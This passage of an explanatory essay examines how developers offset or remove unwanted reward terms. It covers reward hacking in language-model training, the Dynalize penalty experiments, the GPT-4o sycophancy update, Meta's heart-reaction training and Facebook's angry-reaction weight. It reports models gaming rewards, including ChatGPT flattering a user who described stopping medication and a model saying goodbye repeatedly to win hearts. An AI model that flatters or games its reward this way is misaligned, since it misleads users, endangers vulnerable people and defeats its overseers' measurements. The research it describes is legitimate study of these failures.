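Cancelling H in the reward C + H leaves C, the same objective as removal. The subtraction method in this experiment goes further and gives H a negative weight, so that training works against a habit the model already has. A negative weight can do harm if it is too large or is kept too long, because some readers need a caveat or a restatement. The cap avoids part of this problem because its multiplier falls once the average of H is below the limit, and it did about as well as subtraction.

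The comparison doesn't include a base model trained afresh on the clean reward, so it shows only that subtraction worked better than removal on a model that had already learned to hack, not that subtraction is better in general. The method also needs examples of the hack, about 100 to 500 according to Beigi and colleagues, so it may miss a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

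Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argued that penalizing known problems one at a time tends to produce new problems that closely resemble the old ones. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imagined AI whose objective is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, and the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize every known drug, and it starts looking for a new one. After they ban it from administering drugs at all, it considers paying people to administer them, and later an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

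If a penalty blocks the highest-scoring plan, the next-highest is likely to be similar, because whatever made the first plan score well probably makes similar plans score well too. After each penalty the system may behave well for a while, until it becomes capable enough to find the next similar plan.

The argument assumes that the system searches for whatever scores well, and that there are too many options for anyone to list all the neighbours of a banned one. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square serves the same purpose. The argument also assumes that the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. The rules of chess define checkmate, so nobody has to patch a chess program's definition of winning.

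Length only partly meets these conditions. A penalty on word count affects every padded answer, because padding adds words. But a reward model that overrates restatement and lists can still overrate them in a short answer.

Arbital recommends giving an AI a limited set of approved strategies instead of letting it choose any strategy that isn't banned. Paul, a reader commenting on the article, largely accepted the argument but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize one quantity minus improvised penalties, because the design looked doomed to him. Developers of language models now build systems like this.

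A real example of the pattern comes from a naval wargame in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for the game and found an unexpectedly powerful use for the rule that let damaged ships swap places with supply ships. The organizers changed the rules, but the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet.

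Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI could learn from the patches. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too. They could train the robot to infer what all the rules are meant to prevent, instead of adding a rule for every colour. It is an open question whether this would work for subtler values, and Armstrong worried that an AI might learn to manipulate the people writing the patches. The approach also depends on the intended rule being easier to learn than the wrong one. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, but if people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than what they wanted it to do.

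### Penalties written during training

The experiment by Baldo and colleagues, in which a second language model wrote new penalties while a clinical counsellor was training, comes close to a direct test of both ideas. Their method, called Dynalize, uses the reward

reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalized behaviours in the reply).

The second model sees which replies the reward model scored above average and looks for flaws they share. It can add at most one penalty at a time. Another check rejects any proposed penalty that overlaps with an active one, and the system drops a penalty when no reply in a step triggers it.

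Close relatives of earlier behaviours did keep appearing. Of the 20 penalties in the counselling run, five concerned unrequested explanations.

| Training step | Behaviour described by the new penalty |
|---|---|
| 25 | Explaining the science behind a simple activity |
| 57 | Explaining the clinical mechanism when suggesting an exercise |
| 102 | Lecturing on why a symptom matters |
| 162 | Explaining at length why a technique works |
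| 177 | Explaining how a technique works before proposing it |

Excessive length also returned in different forms when Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories. Penalties at steps 25, 30 and 45 targeted stories prolonged by extra scenes, repeated confrontations and epilogues. Later penalties targeted overlong sentimental endings at step 50 and chains of revelations that padded the plot at step 180.

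These lists fit Yudkowsky's prediction, but they probably overstate how much the models were evading penalties. The second model was instructed to look for flaws that the existing penalties did not cover, so it may have renamed parts of an old habit. Some earlier penalties may also have lapsed before a similar one appeared. The last two explanation penalties in the table were among those that targeted less common behaviours, which disappeared within a few steps.

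The prediction also implies that patching should stop helping as training continues, but it helped throughout the 200 training steps. The table gives scores on an outside benchmark for each task.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | **3.92** | **3.80** | **62.1** | **60.5** |

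Scores ended below their peak both with and without the penalties, but they fell much less with them. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. For counselling, the researchers had two other models judge the same conversations, and Dynalize's advantage was at least as large with each. The test is still mild, because Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that keep becoming more capable, and 200 steps of training on a single task may not expand a model's options much.

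Baldo and colleagues also tried something close to Armstrong's suggestion. They collected about 15,000 pairs of replies, each pair to the same prompt, in which the preferred reply triggered none of the penalties and the rejected reply triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the reward model's original 30,000 examples and retrained the reward model. If it had learned a general rule against formulaic replies, a new language model trained on it should have had little left to exploit.

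Instead, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, as before. Retraining did not reduce the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs, which was 78.6 per cent compared with 78.5 originally. When the researchers ran Dynalize with it, the second model wrote 15 penalties, most of them different from the original ones. One was for replies of a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", with no warmth or acknowledgement of what the patient had said. Many of the original penalties were for wordiness, so the retraining may have overcorrected by teaching the reward model to favour replies that were too short.

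This is evidence against the simplest version of learning from patches, in which designers add the examples to the training data and hope that the reward model learns the general rule. Dynalize does generalize to some extent, because its second model reads several replies and describes a whole category of behaviour, such as asking two or more questions at once, instead of banning one phrase. A judge can then recognize the behaviour in wording it has never seen. But the system can write a penalty only after the behaviour has appeared in several replies, and by then training has already begun to reward it.

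## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: mixing several reward signals

An offsetting term can stop working when developers add something else to the objective, even if nobody changes the term itself. This seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that when a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

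### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Its engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in a single model. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, among others. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

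In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The primary signal had been acting as an offset to sycophancy, and it now had less influence on the total reward.

OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing results from groups of users given different versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version was too eager to validate people, but OpenAI released it.

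OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, along with usage and side-by-side preferences. Thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model, so a model that won approval through flattery could do well in both training and testing.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

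### Two ways to tip the balance

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who asked the questions, and these users may be especially likely to favour answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief tends to favour answers that agree with it.

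OpenAI's account gives no weights or scores, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 5 points lower on the thumbs signal. The last row of the table uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 0.5 and a base model that flatters 10 per cent of the time.

| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total: primary only | Total: thumbs added at 0.3 | Total: thumbs added at 0.5 | Total: 70% primary, 30% thumbs |
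|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 4 | **8** | **9.2** | 10 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8.7 | **10.5** | **6.9** |
| Flattering minus honest | −2 | +5 | −2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Flattering share after training | | | 0.2% | 4% | 23% | 12% |

When the developers add the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer gets the higher total, even though the primary signal keeps its weight of 1 and still scores that answer 2 points lower. At 0.3, the honest answer stays ahead. But if the weights must sum to one, giving the thumbs signal 0.3 reduces the primary signal's weight to 0.7, and the flattering answer wins. The same is true of any thumbs weight between about 0.29 and 0.4: the honest answer wins if the primary signal's weight stays at 1, but loses if the weights must sum to one.

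Flattery can also become more common before the flattering answer outscores the honest one. Adding the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3 leaves the honest answer ahead but narrows its lead, which raises the share of flattering answers from 0.2 to 4 per cent.

The same arithmetic explains how changes that each pass a test alone can fail when combined. If three changes each move the difference by 0.8 towards flattery, any one leaves it at −1.2 and any two at −0.4, but all three bring it to +0.4.

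Shapira and colleagues sorted questions by whether a reward model gave higher average scores to answers that endorsed the user's mistake or to answers that corrected it. To test whether the direction of this difference predicts behaviour, they had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, endorsement became more common on questions where endorsing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

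### What weights can and cannot do

How much a signal affects the total reward depends on both its weight and how widely its scores vary. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 but its scores differ by only about 0.1 between answers, it moves the total by about 0.09. A thumbs signal with a weight of 0.1 whose scores differ by 5 moves it by 0.5. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into computer programs, notes that rewards with a large spread can dominate training regardless of the balance the weights were meant to set.

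GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question, sums the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards oppose each other, their sum may hardly vary, so the division magnifies the remaining noise. For example, four answers with totals of 5.00, 5.02, 4.98 and 5.00 produce the same training signal as four with totals of 5, 7, 3 and 5. So if a penalty cancels a bad term almost perfectly and the answers are otherwise equally good, GRPO trains on the small remaining errors as though they were large differences in quality.

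A weighted sum also lets a high score on one signal offset a low score on another. With 70 per cent of the weight on the primary signal and 30 per cent on thumbs, 5 extra points from thumbs offset a loss of up to 2.1 on the primary signal. The flattering answer in the table loses only 2. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that summing the rewards before normalizing them discards information about the separate scores, because GRPO treats two answers with the same total identically, even if one is balanced and the other is excellent in one respect and terrible in another.

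Some compromises never get the highest weighted total, whatever the weights. Suppose a blunt correction scores 10 for candour and 0 for warmth, flattery scores 0 and 10, and a tactful correction scores 4 on both. If the weights sum to one, the tactful correction totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5. If the developers instead require every answer to score at least 4 on both, only the tactful correction qualifies. Requiring an average of 4 on both wouldn't rule out the other two, because a model that alternated between blunt corrections and flattery would average 5 on each.

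### Why adding corrections doesn't make a reward unhackable

Even with many corrective rewards, the total may not be safe to maximize. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy, including those that make random choices, exactly as the true reward does.

The argument is short if policies can choose at random between plans at the start. We can rescale both rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. An unhackable proxy must share a best policy with the true reward. Otherwise, switching from the best policy under the true reward to the best policy under the proxy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. By the same reasoning, the two must also share a worst policy.

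Suppose a policy scores 0.7 on the proxy and 0.3 on the true reward. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both. Moving from the coin toss to the chosen policy raises the proxy by 0.2 and lowers the true reward by 0.2, which is a hack. Such a mixture exists whenever a policy's two scores differ, so an unhackable proxy must agree with the true reward on every policy. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose at random at each step.

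The cleaning robot shows why random choices matter. Suppose the homeowner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and bedroom. If the robot must choose a fixed list of rooms, no change to the list can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. But a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores, on average, 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

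A sum of rewards is also a reward, so the theorem applies to the corrected total as well as the original. An exact cancellation meets the standard, but a nearly exact one does not. Limiting flattery doesn't generally help either, because the theorem holds for any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction, including the set of policies that come close to the proxy's maximum.

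The result changes if there are only finitely many policies to choose from. There is then always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, for instance by giving equal scores to two policies that the true reward scores differently. A company choosing between a handful of finished models is in this position, but its own metric is not guaranteed to be unhackable.

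Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. A correction that cuts the worst possible loss from 10 points to 0.1 is well worth making, even though the reward still counts as hackable under the theorem. They suggest using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

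### A public test with heart reactions

The closest public experiment to OpenAI's update comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with one reward for helpfulness, one for safety, and a third that predicted whether a user would leave a heart. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

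| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart to begin with, so the 28 per cent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

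Hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated overall, but helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. The researchers attribute this to the total amount of optimization being fixed, so that optimizing more for one reward leaves less for another.

They also knew before training that the heart reward sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, so the researchers left most of them in and relied on the safety reward to offset this flaw. The safety score still fell for both models. One possible reason is that each reward had its own set of prompts. The safety reward scored only prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, while the heart reward applied to ordinary conversations. The safety reward could therefore influence ordinary conversations only through what the model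 learned from those other prompts.

Han and colleagues found that trying several weights limited the damage effectively. They considered 0.1 a healthy balance, although the rate of "bye" had already nearly tripled at that weight. For future work, they suggest a constraint that lets the model pursue hearts only while its helpfulness score stays high.

### Separate scales and conditional rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, address the problem of scale by normalizing each reward separately within the group of answers before adding the rewards together. Suppose a model gives two answers, and a program gives each answer one point for correctness and one for format. If one answer earns both points and the other earns neither, GRPO scores them +0.71 and −0.71. It assigns the same scores if the better answer earns only one point and the other still earns neither. With separate normalization,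 the scores are ±1.41 if the better answer leads on both checks and ±0.71 if it leads on only one.

When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, normalizing the rewards separately raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar benefit for an image generator. Training it only to follow the prompt or only for visual appeal lowered its score on the other measure, but training it on both rewards, normalized separately, raised both scores.

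Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the model maximized it early in training while accuracy dropped. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

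They had more success with a conditional reward, in which an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. *What Broke & Why* also recommends this remedy.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length reward, normalized jointly | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Length reward, normalized separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional length reward, normalized jointly | 53.3% | 29.2% |
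| Conditional length reward, normalized separately | **57.7%** | 12.3% |

Only both changes together improved on the original model's accuracy. The conditional reward also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable, so lowering the weight on length steadily produced more long answers.

Neither method corrects a reward that favours the wrong thing. Separate normalization would make a thumbs signal's influence more predictable, but part of that influence would still favour flattery. If the signal's scores hardly varied before, normalization could make the flattery worse by stretching them to the same spread as the others. A conditional reward would give no credit to flattering answers that failed a test of correctness, but the most flattering of the answers that passed could still score highest. The maths experiment also had a reliable test, since a program could compare each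 answer with the known solution, and nobody has a comparable test for relationship advice.

### What OpenAI did after the rollback

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, either there or in its longer statement of 2 May. Critics objected that this left the underlying flaw in place, because a reward that favours agreement still favours it at a lower weight. The rollback withdrew one model but did not make users' ratings a better measure of what helps them.

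The restored version had problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to an update from late March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Georgetown Law noted at the end of July that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or had them independently verified.

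A week later OpenAI released GPT-5 and disclosed a new offset. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

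These large reductions suggest that a direct offset can work well once developers measure the behaviour they want to prevent. But it isn't clear from the card whether thumbs ratings remained among the rewards, or whether the same grader was used for training and testing. If it was, some of the improvement could be masking, with the model avoiding only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognizes. An average can also hide differences between questions. Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty weight that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement could still increase on questions where the original reward favours it most.

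GPT-5's training treated safety rules like a constraint, with the model meant to be as helpful as possible within them. Sycophancy was still handled through one reward among several, and there was still commercial pressure against reducing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

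OpenAI has removed a faulty reward in at least one other case. Its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins by its models to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. On 76 per cent of the datasets the company examined, this reward scored answers with those words above other answers to the same problems. The personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

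Mentions of creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion during training in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, and some of the models' own answers went into later training data. OpenAI therefore removed the reward and filtered the data for creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still mentioned creatures often, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

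## Facebook's angry reaction: demoting posts, then dropping the weight

Several years before OpenAI dropped its goblin reward, Facebook had to choose between offsetting an unwanted reward and removing it. Its News Feed ranking system gave extra points to posts that made people angry. Facebook demoted harmful posts and reduced the extra points before removing those points completely.

### How a post earns its place

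More than a thousand posts may compete for a place in one person's feed. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, explain that a simple model narrows them to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the person is to like, share or comment on each one, and the system combines these predictions into a single score. In simplified form,

score = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(angry) + w₃ × p(comment) + …

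where each p is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that Facebook chooses.

In 2017, people were posting and commenting less on Facebook, and the company wanted to reverse the decline. It made each of its five new emoji reactions, "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", worth five likes. According to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like" and so showed a stronger response. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) gives other values from early 2018: 5 points for resharing a post without comment, 15 for replying to an event invitation and 30 for a substantial comment.

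The unwanted term was w₂ × p(angry). It entered the objective along with the terms for the other reactions, without anyone setting out to reward anger. An angry click is hard to interpret, because it may express outrage at an injustice the post reports or dislike of the post itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this would have made Facebook show them more posts like them.

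A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

Publishers and politicians, rather than a training algorithm, did much of the searching for what scored well on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were going viral while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. These complaints were about the new weights as a whole, especially those on comments and reshares, so they don't show how much the angry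 reaction contributed.

### Halving a billion points

Facebook's main offset was demotion. When its systems classified a post as harmful, they multiplied its score by a fraction, which cut the score by 50 to 90 per cent according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked findings.

Demotion worked for most posts, because an average post scored a few hundred points and losing half of them pushed it well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion.

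| Score before demotion | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

If the other posts in a feed score about 300, the billion-point post stays at the top after either cut. Facebook would have to halve the post's score 22 times to bring it below 300. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

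In the simplified formula, a score can't exceed the sum of the weights, because no probability is greater than 1, so the extreme scores presumably came from other parts of the system. For example, Facebook weighted live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts. A ceiling on scores would have made the demotions more effective. If no post could score more than 1,000, a 90 per cent cut would leave a demoted post with at most 100.

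Fractional demotion also leaves publishers a reason to provoke people. Suppose that for every 1,000 viewers, a recipe gets 100 likes, while a provocative political post gets 40 likes and 60 angry reactions. The table shows the points each post earns per 1,000 viewers, with scores that beat the recipe's in bold.

| Weight of an angry reaction | Recipe | Provocative post | Provocative post, demoted by half |
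|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | **340** | **170** |
| 4 | 100 | **280** | **140** |
| 1.5 | 100 | **130** | 65 |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

At the original weight, halving the provocative post's score still leaves it above the recipe. Each further angry reaction still adds 2.5 points, so the publisher can make up for the demotion by provoking more people. With 128 angry reactions instead of 60, the demoted post would score 340 again.

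Demoting posts more harshly as anger increased could remove this incentive. In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionately angry reactions. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists a launch note about using p(anger) to reduce the influence of angry reactions on ranking. Merrill and Oremus found no record of how widely Facebook used the April mechanism or how well it worked.

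### From five points to none

Facebook first cut the weight in 2018, making every emoji reaction worth four likes instead of five. In the example, this doesn't change which post wins.

In July 2019, staff began circulating a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. They considered this technically easier than identifying toxic comments. Changing a weight requires no judgement about individual posts, so it also affects harmful posts that the detectors miss. But the company would have had to accept that some emotions should count for more than others. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", and the company dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute.

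Further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, and in 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of each reaction to 1.5 likes. In the example, the provocative post now ranks above the recipe unless Facebook detects and demotes it.

In September 2020, Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, which removed the term. According to Metz, a July document shows that staff had consulted the communications department about whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly. At 0.5, the provocative post would earn 70 points and lose to the recipe, but its publisher would still gain from each extra angry reaction.

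After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. According to one document, users were as active on Facebook as before.

The angry reaction's small share of total points may explain why removing its weight had so little downside. According to a 2020 document, users in a typical week clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have produced only about 2.1 billion points, compared with 55 billion from "love" and 63 billion from "like". But those points were concentrated on the posts where they did the most harm.

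### How strong the evidence is

These findings come from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. News organizations obtained the redacted copies that Congress received. Merrill and Oremus, writing in the Washington Post, don't report how large the reductions were or how the data scientists measured them. Nieman Lab (2021) repeated the result but relied on their article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

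Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, and some of the improvement may have come from those changes. It raised "love" to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had used to push posts up the feed. According to Metz, the planned changes also excluded deleted comments.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the Post's headline and opening mislead readers into thinking that Facebook singled out anger, when all five emoji had the same weight. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but it doesn't undermine the case for removing the weight, because a provocative post earned five points for each angry reaction regardless of what the other emoji were worth. Techdirt's rewritten version also wrongly says that only "angry" fell to four points in 2018, whereas Merrill and Oremus report that all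 the reactions did.

### What the score still rewarded

Facebook removed one reward for provocation, but others remained. Suppose the provocative post in the example also attracts five substantial comments from people denouncing it. At the 2018 value of 30 points each, the comments raise its score from 40 to 190, well above the recipe's 100. According to an internal memo from November 2018, described by Metz, posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and the same pattern held for other publishers.

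"Haha" and "wow" also kept a positive weight, although Facebook's researchers had found both more often on toxic posts and misinformation. The company kept a multiplier of up to 600 on live video until the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, when it cut the maximum to 60.

Reshares remained a larger problem. One part of the score, called "downstream MSI" after Facebook's term "meaningful social interactions", raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this part of the score for political and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it materially reduced interactions. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and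 shares on political posts.

Predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time, is still central to how Facebook ranks posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists predictions such as whether a person will scroll past a post, open it in full screen or interact with the friend who posted it. Meta also uses separate processes to limit the spread of problematic content.

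### Ranking by other signals

Platforms have a commercial reason to keep engagement in the score. Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by Engagement* that people given engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform and are more likely to keep using it than people given chronological feeds. Removing a single harmful signal is therefore much easier for a company to accept than removing engagement altogether.

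Another approach is to ask people what they think of a post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms had found at least one survey-based prediction that correlated with long-term use, but that clear public evidence was lacking. Meta has since published some results in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Meta engineers asked viewers how well a video matched their interests, trained a model to predict the answers and added its predictions to the ranking score. In tests on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Violations of content rules fell by only 0.34 per cent.

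Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, instead asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. If the predicted probability of a positive answer, p, was above 0.76, the system added a fixed bonus to the existing score. If p was below 0.38, it subtracted

β × (0.38 − p),

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. Over 14 days, reported content fell by 1.36 percentage points and negative feedback by 1.53, while use of the platform rose very slightly. The subtraction can never exceed 0.38 points, so it can change the order of posts only if their scores are close together. Against a billion-point score, it would do even less than Facebook's fractional demotions.

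Both methods leave engagement in the objective, and survey respondents judge their own enjoyment, not a post's effect on others. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, compared with a chronological feed. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content, but it may have favoured posts that matched their existing views.

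In a field test described by Northwestern University (2026), other researchers changed the mix of posts directly. They compared three feeds: one based on engagement, one in chronological order, and one that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts and promoted constructive discussion. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test around the 2024 US presidential election, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months, assigning 9,386 people to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, while time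 on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Users also reported slightly worse experiences.

One of the five alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and had no statistically significant effect on polarization. Another promoted the same kinds of posts but also demoted insulting or outraged ones, and reduced an index of polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding demotion reduced polarization further.

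A third alternative added articles from reliable news sources. It reduced polarization by about the same amount, 0.044 standard deviations, but worsened users' experience by 0.068.

The effects may be small partly because the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also started with the 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected, so the platforms' ranking systems still determined most of what people could see. But a larger change to the feed may not change attitudes. In earlier experiments with Meta, researchers limited reshares or restored a chronological feed, and neither change affected polarization.

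## Housing adverts on Facebook: a fairness correction on a biased ranking

Facebook ranks adverts much as it ranks posts, partly by predicting how each person will respond. It could drop the angry reaction from the News Feed score without losing much, but it can't so easily drop the prediction of who will click on an advert, because that is much of what advertisers pay for. That prediction can also lead Facebook to show housing adverts mostly to one sex or race. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a US government lawsuit over this by agreeing to remove one advertising tool and add a correction to the ranking.

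### How an advert for everyone can reach mostly men

Meta holds an auction each time a user is eligible to see an advert, as *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains. The advert with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

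total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each person.

Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click to advertise a flat to everyone in a city, and the advert's quality score is zero. Meta predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1.6 per cent of women will click, so the advert is worth 20 cents in an auction for a man and 16 cents in an auction for a woman. If the best rival advert is always worth 18 cents, the landlord's advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In practice, predictions vary from person to person, so real audiences are less lopsided, but an auction can still turn a modest difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees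 the advert.

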